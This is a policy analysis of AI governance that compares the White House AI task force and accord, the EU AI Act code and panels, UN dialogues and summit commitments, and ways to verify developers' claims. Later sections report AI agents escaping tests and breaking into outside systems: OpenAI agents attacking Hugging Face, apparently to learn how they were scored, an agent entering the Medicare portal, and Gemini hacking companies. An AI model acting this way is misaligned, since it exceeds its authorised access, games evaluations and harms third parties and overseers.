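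According to a White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. Officials familiar with the plans had already told The Wall Street Journal that the government would rely mainly on industry to manage risks. But in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor says the government won't "sit around and wait" for companies to report that they have done their work. These accounts could be compatible if companies manage the risks and officials check the results, but the task force would then need people qualified to check them.

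Clayton compares this approach with finance, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission developed risk models with industry, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The comparison omits that those regulators can inspect the firms they oversee and punish violations under laws that Congress passed. Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority the new role carried, MeriTalk reports. Some members of the force have legal powers in their own jobs, such as Ferguson, whose commission can investigate companies, but the announcement did not give the force itself any such powers.

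Kupor also has a connection to the people who will advise the force. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that he was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. A past job doesn't prove bias, and Kupor's experience may help him recognise a bad argument from an investor. But the connection makes it more important that the public can see who drafted the risk study and why.

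### Sacks, Rice and the limits of the exemption

The force would easily qualify for the exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act if it had only the officials named above. But the charter also reportedly lists Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, as "external participants". The Act doesn't use that term, so whether the exemption applies depends on what the two do.

The most relevant legal test comes from a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. The group formally consisted of officials, but two outside organisations alleged that energy executives and lobbyists had participated so fully that they were members in practice. In 2005, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that such a group remains exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act if no outsider has a vote or, when the group decides by consensus, a veto. Outsiders can therefore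 attend meetings, present evidence and persuade all the officials without counting as members.

Under that test, the force is probably exempt if Sacks and Rice can speak but not vote. It would then not have to open its meetings, publish its working papers or balance its membership. If either has a vote or a veto, the group is no longer made up wholly of officials, and the Act would normally apply to its advisory work. Sacks may hold temporary government status as co-chair of the science council, but that wouldn't make the group exempt, because the exemption covers only full-time and permanent part-time officials.

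The administration could also argue that the force is mainly operational and so falls outside the Act, which applies to groups that give advice and not to officials who coordinate policy. This is plausible for some of the force's work, but the 120-day report is clearly advice to the president. Clayton could invoke a separate exemption for committees that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets up or uses, but he would have to determine that national security prevents the committee from complying. That argument looks weaker, because Trump created the force and it reports to the White House.

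Outsiders would struggle to establish any of this, because they would need to know how the force makes decisions, and the records that would show it are private if the exemption applies. The Act also gives citizens no express right to sue. The simplest remedy would be for the White House to publish the full charter with a sentence on whether external participants can vote.

David Sacks, who co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, was Trump's first AI and crypto "czar" until his time as a special government employee ran out. In 2025, the White House gave him waivers to work on both subjects despite his remaining investments. The New York Times reported that November that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied that he had used the job to enrich himself, and his side said he had followed the ethics rules. The count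 of 449 depends on a broad definition of AI ties, since many software companies now use AI in some way.

Rice's interests have received much less attention. She is a partner in a consulting firm that advises companies on international affairs, and she was on the board of C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses and governments, for many years. Press accounts of the charter don't mention what she or Sacks currently owns, or whether either filed a disclosure for the force. If they are taking part as private citizens, the conflict-of-interest law for government employees doesn't cover them in that role.

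Sacks is the harder case because he co-chairs the council that will write the risk study and takes part in the force that will receive it. The public has a better chance of following the council's work, since the council is an advisory committee under the Act and its full membership should consider the study at an announced meeting, open to the public except where the subject is secret. The force can then rewrite or ignore the study in private. It can also consult companies without appointing them to anything, as when it met the White House accord's signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

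### The Homeland Security board of 2024

The Biden administration gave frontier developers a more direct advisory role. In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which would advise on protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports. Ten ran technology companies: Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Huang, Su, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google, and the heads of Amazon Web Services, IBM, Adobe and Cisco. The board also included the heads of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman.

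The other members included civil rights leaders, academics, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle. Technology executives held fewer than half the seats, and several members came from companies that buy AI systems and would have to use them safely. An airline's chief executive, for example, has good reason to ask whether a supplier's model is reliable. But business representatives still held a majority, and critics objected that companies were helping to write the guidance for their own products.

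The board was not especially open. Biden's order created it under a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt a committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, therefore chose its varied membership at his own discretion, and his successor could have chosen differently.

In November 2024, the department published a voluntary framework it had developed with the board. The framework recommended separate responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. It recommended that developers, for example, test models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessment.

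On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees the same day. The board had lasted about nine months. After publishing the framework, it had just over nine weeks to ask whether companies were following it, which was too little time to fairly test whether its members would follow their own advice.

### How the EU separates interests from evaluation

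The European Union's AI Act puts company representatives and independent experts in different bodies. Article 67 creates an advisory forum, which includes company representatives and gives technical advice to the European Commission and a board of member states. Article 68 creates a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

| | Advisory forum (Article 67) | Scientific panel (Article 68) |
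|---|---|---|
| Members | Industry, start-ups, smaller businesses, civil society and academia | Individual scientific and technical experts |
| Company employees | Allowed | Excluded if they work for an AI provider |
| Main safeguard | Balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between large and small businesses | Independence from AI providers, with public declarations of interests |
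| Main work | Opinions, recommendations and a public annual report | Methods for testing models, advice on classifying them, and warnings about serious risks |

The Commission chooses the members of both the forum and the panel, though several public agencies and European standards bodies also have permanent seats on the forum. A Google executive could argue for a lighter reporting rule on the forum, where a consumer group could respond, but could not join the panel that tells regulators whether a Google model poses a serious risk.

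The panel is subject to the stricter rule and has more influence over enforcement than the forum. Unlike the forum, it can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 when it suspects that a general-purpose model presents a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model.

Trump's science council combines the two jobs. Its members have the long industry experience a forum would want, but the force has also asked them to assess risk, for which the EU would require independence from AI companies. The United States could separate the jobs without copying the EU's regulations. The White House could keep the council as it is and give the study of model control to people without a stake in an AI company. But the EU's arrangement also has a drawback, because the panel can't appoint some of the people who best understand frontier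 models, who work for the companies that built them.

### The case for executives as advisers

Executives know things that officials may not, such as how long a chip takes to produce, how much a safety test adds to the cost of a model, and which rules a company would move abroad to avoid. The government has little expertise of its own. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the federal centre that tests AI models had $10 million a year and no permanent director. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much money. Until the government hires more specialists, it will need industry's help.

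A chief executive often isn't the right person to ask. Zuckerberg can explain why Meta would resist a licensing rule, but an engineer who ran last month's tests can probably explain the results better. The government can question that engineer without giving anyone from Meta a say in the final recommendation. It could also spend more on its own testing centre, as OpenAI has urged policymakers to do.

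Another argument for appointing executives is that they work quickly. They are used to making decisions with incomplete information, and they can order their staff to produce figures within days. This would help a task force with 120 days to study everything from pathogens to the water supply. However, Trump took 14 months to appoint anyone to the science council after re-establishing it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act can't explain a delay that long, since it requires only about two weeks' notice for meetings. Speed is also a poor reason to trust a study of risk if the committee worked fast because its members already agreed.

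Unlike an academic panel, executives can also carry out what they recommend. If Huang helps write a standard for tracking chips, he can tell Nvidia to adopt it, and he will find it embarrassing to call the standard unworkable later. When Zuckerberg joined the science council, he said in TechRadar's *Trump names new White House council* that he wanted to work with other industry leaders to help America lead the world in AI.

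This kind of commitment is worth most when the advice goes against the adviser's interests. Executives will readily commit to measures they already planned, or to ones that hurt their competitors more than themselves. They have less reason to propose strict liability or a limit on new data centres, even if the evidence supports either. A president who wants to know whether such measures are necessary needs other people to take part when the council drafts its recommendations.

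## Companies as participants and signatories in summits, codes and accords

Companies can also take part in a forum, help draft a text, or sign one. Governments are free to ignore what participants say, but a company that helps draft a text can change the wording before anyone has to follow it. A company that signs makes a promise, though it can refuse to sign until it likes the terms. Companies don't always do all three. Meta took part in the talks on the EU's code of practice for AI models and then refused to sign it.

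The results also differ in who enforces them. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules. Under co-regulation, the state sets the aims and the legal framework, lets companies and others work out much of the detail, and can enforce the result. In a consultation, the state asks for views and decides alone. A document's name does not reliably show which of these it is, since an "accord" signed by a president can be self-regulation and a "voluntary" code can be co-regulation.

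### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a large consultation. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) allows up to two days of meetings a year, with a plenary for everyone, a separate segment for governments, and discussions by theme. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary of the meetings.

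The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from outside government. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries.

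Companies could attend the Dialogue if accredited and registered. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, nobody could come purely in a personal capacity, so a Google employee there represented Google, unlike one on the UN scientific panel.

None of them had much time to speak. The programme in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* gave governments two hours on the first day and the multistakeholder plenary one hour. The government speeches did not fit into two hours and continued for another 90 minutes the next afternoon. In the multistakeholder hour, people in the room could speak for three minutes each before their microphones switched off, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. At that rate, 20 speakers would have filled the hour, and the organisers also wanted time for a panel.

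The first three speakers came from a youth nonprofit, a network of cities and a technology park in Kyrgyzstan. Luisa Franco Machado, who runs the nonprofit, complained that public institutions keep signing large contracts with the companies they are supposed to regulate. The speaker from Kyrgyzstan promoted an open-source speech model that runs on an ordinary laptop.

Few frontier developers sent anyone prominent to the UN meeting that was open to every country. The United Nations' *Featured Attendees (2026)* lists Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton; Yossi Matias, who runs Google Research; and managers from the Indian firm Infosys and the South Korean telecoms company KT. It lists nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI, though these companies may have sent less senior staff. Being on the list doesn't mean that a person spoke. The heads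 of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council eleven weeks later, so its 15 members had more access to them than the countries at the open meeting did.

Industry had a voice on a panel on the second day through a speaker from Silicon Valley who works with AI companies. She made reasonable suggestions, though nobody had to respond to them. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, she asked for rules that are "technology informed" and don't go out of date as soon as governments finish them. She wanted common standards for evaluating models, but more flexible rules for using them, because a hospital and a bank face different risks. She also wanted governments to reward companies that build in safeguards.

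Companies could also take part through written comments, and the organisers received more than 1,500 submissions in the six months before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Capacity-building largely means computing power, data and training, and some of the companies in Geneva sell all three. A government that attends a forum mainly to get this help therefore has a reason to be polite to potential suppliers.

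In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions expressed disappointment that opportunities for direct engagement between governments and everyone else "remained limited". They asked for at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels and confirmation when someone is added to the speakers' list. They also wanted countries to measure trustworthiness with shared benchmarks grounded in human rights law rather than "vendor-led metrics".

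The session produced only the co-chairs' summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence", including the view that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Nobody voted on or signed the summary, so speaking in Geneva did not commit a company to anything.

### What governments will negotiate in New York

The co-chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. At its session opening in September 2027, the General Assembly will draw on these understandings in its review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that led to the Dialogue.

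Companies will have no seat in these consultations, and only governments have to agree to the wording. The co-chairs do have to take account of earlier summaries and of "contributions from other stakeholders", so a company can send in a paper. It can also lobby a friendly government.

The text will probably be weak, because governments lowered their ambitions before the Dialogue began. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes how the drafts changed in the summer of 2025. The June version provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. In July this became a declaration, which governments would still have negotiated formally. The final version provides only for consultations and common understandings, with no set legal form. Companies therefore lose little by being left out. They would have more reason to object if governments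 were writing a text that national regulators had to apply.

### Company seats at the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Frontier developers have had a more prominent role in a separate series of summits, organised by host governments rather than the UN. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Only governments signed its declaration, but on the second day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak brought a small group of like-minded governments together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They supported a plan for governments to help test new models before release. China had signed the declaration but was not in that group.

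At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks defining the level at which risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is still the strictest promise companies have made at a summit, but each company set its own limits and no regulator could enforce them.

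The Paris summit of February 2025 was much larger, with over 1,000 participants, and focused more on investment. Many chief executives attended but made no comparable new promise on safety. Anthropic called the event a missed opportunity. The United States and Britain refused to sign the governments' statement.

At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, which included a huge public exhibition, developers made voluntary commitments to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test models better in more languages. Both commitments are useful, especially for countries whose languages most developers neglect, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

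Over four summits, companies became more prominent while the hosts asked them for easier promises. Someone still has to ask about commitments like those made in Seoul at the next meeting, even if the hosts could argue that they never expired and did not need repeating. By 2026 the organisers had other priorities.

### Drafting the EU Code of Practice

Companies took part in writing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which a regulator would later use to judge them. The AI Act, passed in 2024, sets broad legal duties for developers but leaves much of the practical detail, such as what a proper risk assessment involves, to this code, which was drawn up with help from outsiders.

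Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process in September 2024, among them developers, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. They divided into four working groups, which covered:

- transparency and copyright;
- identifying and assessing "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models;
- technical measures against those risks;
- the way companies organise their own risk management.

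Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures. The chairs published three drafts for comment and finished the text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. This was partly because the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office invite model providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics may only "support" the process. Another reason is that only a developer can explain whether it could run a particular test in the weeks before a release.

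Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that these workshops gave big technology companies privileged access. Other participants mostly had to make their case in very large online meetings, where they typed questions and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. Reporters Without Borders had left in March because it thought the drafts did too little to protect reliable information.

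One change between drafts supports the critics' suspicions. The second draft required every signatory with a highly capable model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of additional risks to consider. Companies had lobbied for a narrower list, but that doesn't show the workshops caused the change. The chairs also had to stay within the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only dangers specific to the most capable models.

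The final code still requires developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, assess each model before release, and send the AI Office a report on it. They generally have to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, so a deadline of days would change practice.

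### Who signed the code and what a signature is worth

By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

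Signing the code is voluntary, but companies such as Meta must obey the AI Act in Europe whether or not they sign. Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply, while other companies must prove compliance in some other way. The Commission also told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

These advantages became more valuable on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, the maximum would be roughly $6 billion.

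To fine a company, the Commission has to show that the company broke the Act, withheld information or refused access to a model. Breaking the code is not enough on its own. But a signatory that ignores its commitments loses its simplest defence, and the Commission must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so the first hard cases may involve newer models.

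This is co-regulation. Elected legislators set the duties, independent chairs worked out the details with help from companies and others, and a public authority can enforce the law. Companies can still influence the text, and evidently did, but they cannot later decide that it no longer applies to them.

### The White House accord, clause by clause

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed President Biden's voluntary AI commitments in 2023, are not among these signatories.

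The accord starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then sets out "four layers of controls and audits". On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies and agreed dates for parts of the plan. The table combines the accord's wording, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, with the White House statement's dates, as reported by CNA and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

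| Layer | Promise in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
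| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Banks and other large companies have organised risk management in much this way for years. The people who run a system control its risks, a second team checks their work, an auditor checks both, and the board receives the results. This makes it harder for one department to hide a problem, provided the checkers have enough independence and technical access.

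The first layer is the most important, since the others exist to check it. Its wording closely fits the incidents of 2026, in which models broke into outside systems during tests. It covers training as well as deployment, so it applies before a model reaches the public. But the accord doesn't define "frontier model" or specify how good a control must be to count as "robust".

The third layer lets each company choose and pay its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Companies also choose their own financial auditors, but American law requires auditors of listed companies to register with a public board that inspects their work. There is no equivalent board for AI auditors, and the accord lets each company decide what its auditor may see.

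The value of the fourth layer depends on who controls the board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the directors on an independent committee would still owe him their seats. Some companies already have something similar, such as the safety and security committee that has been on OpenAI's board since 2024.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The companies commit to the four layers whether or not that happens. Trump also signed the accord, but none of the layers requires the government to do anything.

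CBS News reported that Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

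### What the December dates change

The meeting of 3 December made the accord easier to check, because companies agreed to hire auditors by 1 January. It is easier to verify whether a company has hired an auditor than whether its controls are "robust".

The order of the dates is odd, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards, and auditors normally check a company against standards that already exist. The auditors could sensibly use January to learn about the systems. They could also help write the standards, but then they would later be judging their own advice.

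The first layer also has no completion date. By the end of December, companies only have to announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that keep their models out of other people's systems. They could publish a timeline that runs for years without breaking the agreement. Some of the controls may be hard to build, and a rushed deadline could produce controls that appear adequate but fail in practice. But several of these companies have already had models break into real systems, so a date for interim measures would have been reasonable.

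The White House's wording doesn't make clear whether the "minimum internal standards" are the same for all six companies. If each writes its own, a company with low standards could pass its audit more easily than one with high standards, and nobody could compare the results. Common standards would be more useful but take longer to negotiate.

The White House also used the same meeting to reassure the public about cryptography. According to CNA, officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in the field "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The companies may well be right, but some of them are in effect vouching for the safety of their own industry's discoveries, and their agreement gives the government credibility. Signatories can lend a government credibility in this way even on subjects that the text they signed does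 not cover.

### The accord and the code compared

| | White House accord | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The text names no author and speaks for the companies ("each of our companies") | Independent chairs, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants and separate workshops for developers |
| Who checks? | An internal team, an auditor chosen by the company, and a committee of its board | The company and usually an outside evaluator, then the Commission's AI Office |
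| What follows a breach? | No penalty in the accord | No penalty for breaking the code itself, but fines of up to 3% of turnover for breaking the AI Act |
| Does the public see the result? | No duty to publish audits; the companies agreed in December to announce their roadmaps | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The accord and the code differ most in what happens after an auditor finds a serious problem. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, which is supposed to get the problem fixed, and the government might never find out. Under the code, the AI Office receives the company's own risk report and can ask for more information or do its own evaluation of the model.

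The code is weaker on openness than on enforcement. Companies have to publish only when it helps with systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details from what they publish. There are good reasons to keep some information, such as instructions for getting round a safeguard, secret. But a reader outside the Commission will have trouble telling whether a company removed a passage because it was dangerous or embarrassing.

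Three of the accord's six signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had already signed the whole code, so the accord may add little to what they were doing for the EU, apart from the dates. Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker, was not on the Commission's first list of signatories. Meta's case suggests that a text can attract many signatures simply because it requires little. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", although his company had rejected the code a year earlier. The accord has no fines and no chapter on copyright, which made it much easier for Meta to accept.

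American law might still give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about their products, and for decades it has treated broken promises in privacy policies as deception. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the commission could probably bring a case. A promise to have "robust" controls would be harder to enforce, and in either case the commission would first have to learn about the breach. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so a case would mean acting against companies that his task force has been working with.

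The commitments that Biden obtained in 2023, which also covered outside testing and security, among other subjects, give some idea of how companies treat such promises. In 2025, researchers led by Jennifer Wang scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain what a model has learned, the companies averaged only 17%. These figures measure disclosure more than conduct, since a company that kept its commitments without publicizing its work would have scored badly. But the public can hardly give companies credit for safeguards it cannot see, and the accord has the same weakness.

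### A self-regulatory organisation for AI

The companies' promise to meet regularly could lead to a more formal arrangement. Task force chair Jay Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

Clayton knows the model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020. The SEC oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that most American stockbrokers must join by law. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them, but the SEC must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. This makes FINRA an example of co-regulation.

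There is a good case for trying a similar organization for AI. Its members would fund it, so it could afford engineers whom the government can't easily hire. It could update a testing standard in weeks, while a federal regulation often takes years. It could also solve one of the accord's main problems by making every company meet the same standards and choosing the auditors itself.

The American nuclear industry is a somewhat encouraging precedent. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect its members' plants. The companies took the institute seriously because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers have a similar reason to worry about one another, since OpenAI's incidents in 2026 led to demands for regulation of the whole industry.

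But nuclear operators also had a government regulator that could shut down their plants, and the SEC oversees brokers. No American agency licenses frontier models. A self-regulatory organisation with no regulator above it could ask a company to delay a release, but the company could leave the organisation and release the model anyway. Congress could make membership compulsory, but courts would then probably insist that a public agency be able to review the organisation's decisions. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

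Another problem is that an organisation made up of the accord's signatories would have only six members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without endangering itself. Each of the six would provide a large share of the budget and staff, so any of them could do serious damage by leaving. The other five might also hesitate to punish a company for something they had done themselves. Anthropic's models, for example, got into outside systems during tests much as OpenAI's did.

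The companies would also have to be careful about antitrust law, because they are competitors. They can usually agree on how to test for a dangerous capability, but an agreement to hold back new models could look like an illegal limit on competition, even if they made it for safety reasons. The president's signature on the accord doesn't protect them from that claim. This is one of the better arguments for legislation, because Congress could allow the companies to coordinate on safety and decide who should supervise them.

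Finally, the people most at risk would not be members. FINRA mainly protects investors, who can complain about their brokers and take them to arbitration. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and neither were the Australians whose government health insurance portal an agent entered. An AI organisation would need to let such outsiders bring complaints and give them some seats on its board. FINRA's board includes both public and industry members, but the accord provides only for meetings of the companies.

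## Whether a council can check what developers tell it

A developer may give a council a statement, a disclosure or a verified finding. A statement is a claim that the council has to take on trust. A disclosure gives details that others could check, such as dates, logs or test results. A verified finding is a conclusion that someone independent of the company reached by examining the evidence.

According to KBC, Anthropic's Dave Orr told the Australian inquiry about breaches of government websites, "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked." This statement would have been a disclosure if Anthropic had given the committee its search method and results, and a verified finding if an outsider had repeated the search on the same transcripts.

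A single message can mix these categories. When OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, it described a flaw in the agency's statistics portal and offered supporting evidence. The agency's own staff confirmed the flaw five days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI also wrote that its review had found "no evidence" of access to patients' records. Finding the flaw was not enough to confirm that. The agency needed a forensic investigation, which was still under way when the prime minister announced the breach.

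### Five ways to check a developer's claims

| Means | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute | What a model can do, and how well its safeguards work, in the version the company supplies | Events in training, and changes to later versions |
| Outside auditor | Whether the company follows its own procedures | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Evaluator inside the company | Unreleased models, near-misses and staff concerns as they arise | Whatever managers withhold |
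| Mandatory incident report | Events that officials would not have known to ask about | Events that the company has not noticed or the law does not cover |
| Document demand | Who knew what, and when | Anything nobody wrote down or officials did not think to request |

Even with full access to a model, testers can measure the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Those methods could miss a serious mistake the agent made before reaching that result. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal while researching medical spending, so a test that scored only its answer would have missed the intrusion.

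Auditors and outside evaluators usually see what their contracts allow. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. Under the White House accord, auditors report to company boards. According to MeriTalk, Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force has suggested adding a government check so that officials could verify compliance themselves and take enforcement action.

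An outsider's presence doesn't guarantee that the public will hear about an incident. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

An evaluator inside the company, with the "employee-like access" that the Australian inquiry recommended, could learn much more. They might see an alarm on the day it goes off and ask the engineers about it. American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners have a legal right to see the books and an agency to report to. An AI evaluator who is there by the company's consent has neither, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from telling a council anything.

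Demands for documents are more useful when a false answer has consequences. On 29 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models, and another set, sent to more than 30 companies, about training data and copyright. The requests are binding, and the Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself.

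### What a council could have known about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. No council could have known about the attack until Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. A council could then have asked Hugging Face what it had seen, but would not yet have known which developer to ask, because OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

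OpenAI made this public later in July. A committee meeting in early August could have compared two accounts, both from companies with an interest in the story. Hugging Face could show what the agents had done on its servers, but OpenAI held the records of their instructions, their reasoning and the test they had escaped from.

METR, a nonprofit whose president later testified to the Senate, published the first independent account of the attack on 26 August, a little over six weeks after it happened. OpenAI published a technical report the same day. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scoring them. Hugging Face could hardly have established that motive from its server logs.

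METR's work made OpenAI's account much easier to check, but OpenAI had to agree to the investigation and held most of the records. An outside investigator has more trouble noticing that a file is missing than finding a contradiction in the files it receives. The House Democrats' deadline for OpenAI's answers was 24 August, two days before there was an independent report to compare them with.

By 23 September the Security Council was much better able to check what developers told it, because its members could read the companies' reports, METR's investigation and the UN panel's brief before hearing Altman and Delangue. They had about as much evidence about the Hugging Face attack as a council could reasonably expect ten weeks after it.

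They had far less information about other incidents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* notes that OpenAI had known since August about the Medicare breach, which Albanese revealed only that day. Nothing in the Council's procedure required Altman to tell members about other incidents, so even a well-prepared delegate might not have known to ask.

### What a council could have known about the Medicare breach

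Almost 100 pages of Australian government emails and text messages make it possible to reconstruct the Medicare case in detail. The first date in the table is the US date, and it was already 19 June in Australia.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What a council could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent reaches non-public files on the Medicare portal | Nothing, and OpenAI had not noticed either |
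| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Nothing, unless OpenAI had chosen to report it |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public | Nothing, because the agency did not see the email until the next afternoon |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and reports the case to Australia's cyber security centre | A verified finding, if officials had shared it in private |
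| 23 September | Albanese announces the breach | The outline of the case and the dates of OpenAI's delay |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions in Sydney | The company's explanation |
| 23 November | The government tables the emails and messages | Much of what officials knew, and when |

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the intrusion, then knew about it for at least 29 days before emailing Australia. Albanese announced the breach 13 days after that email.

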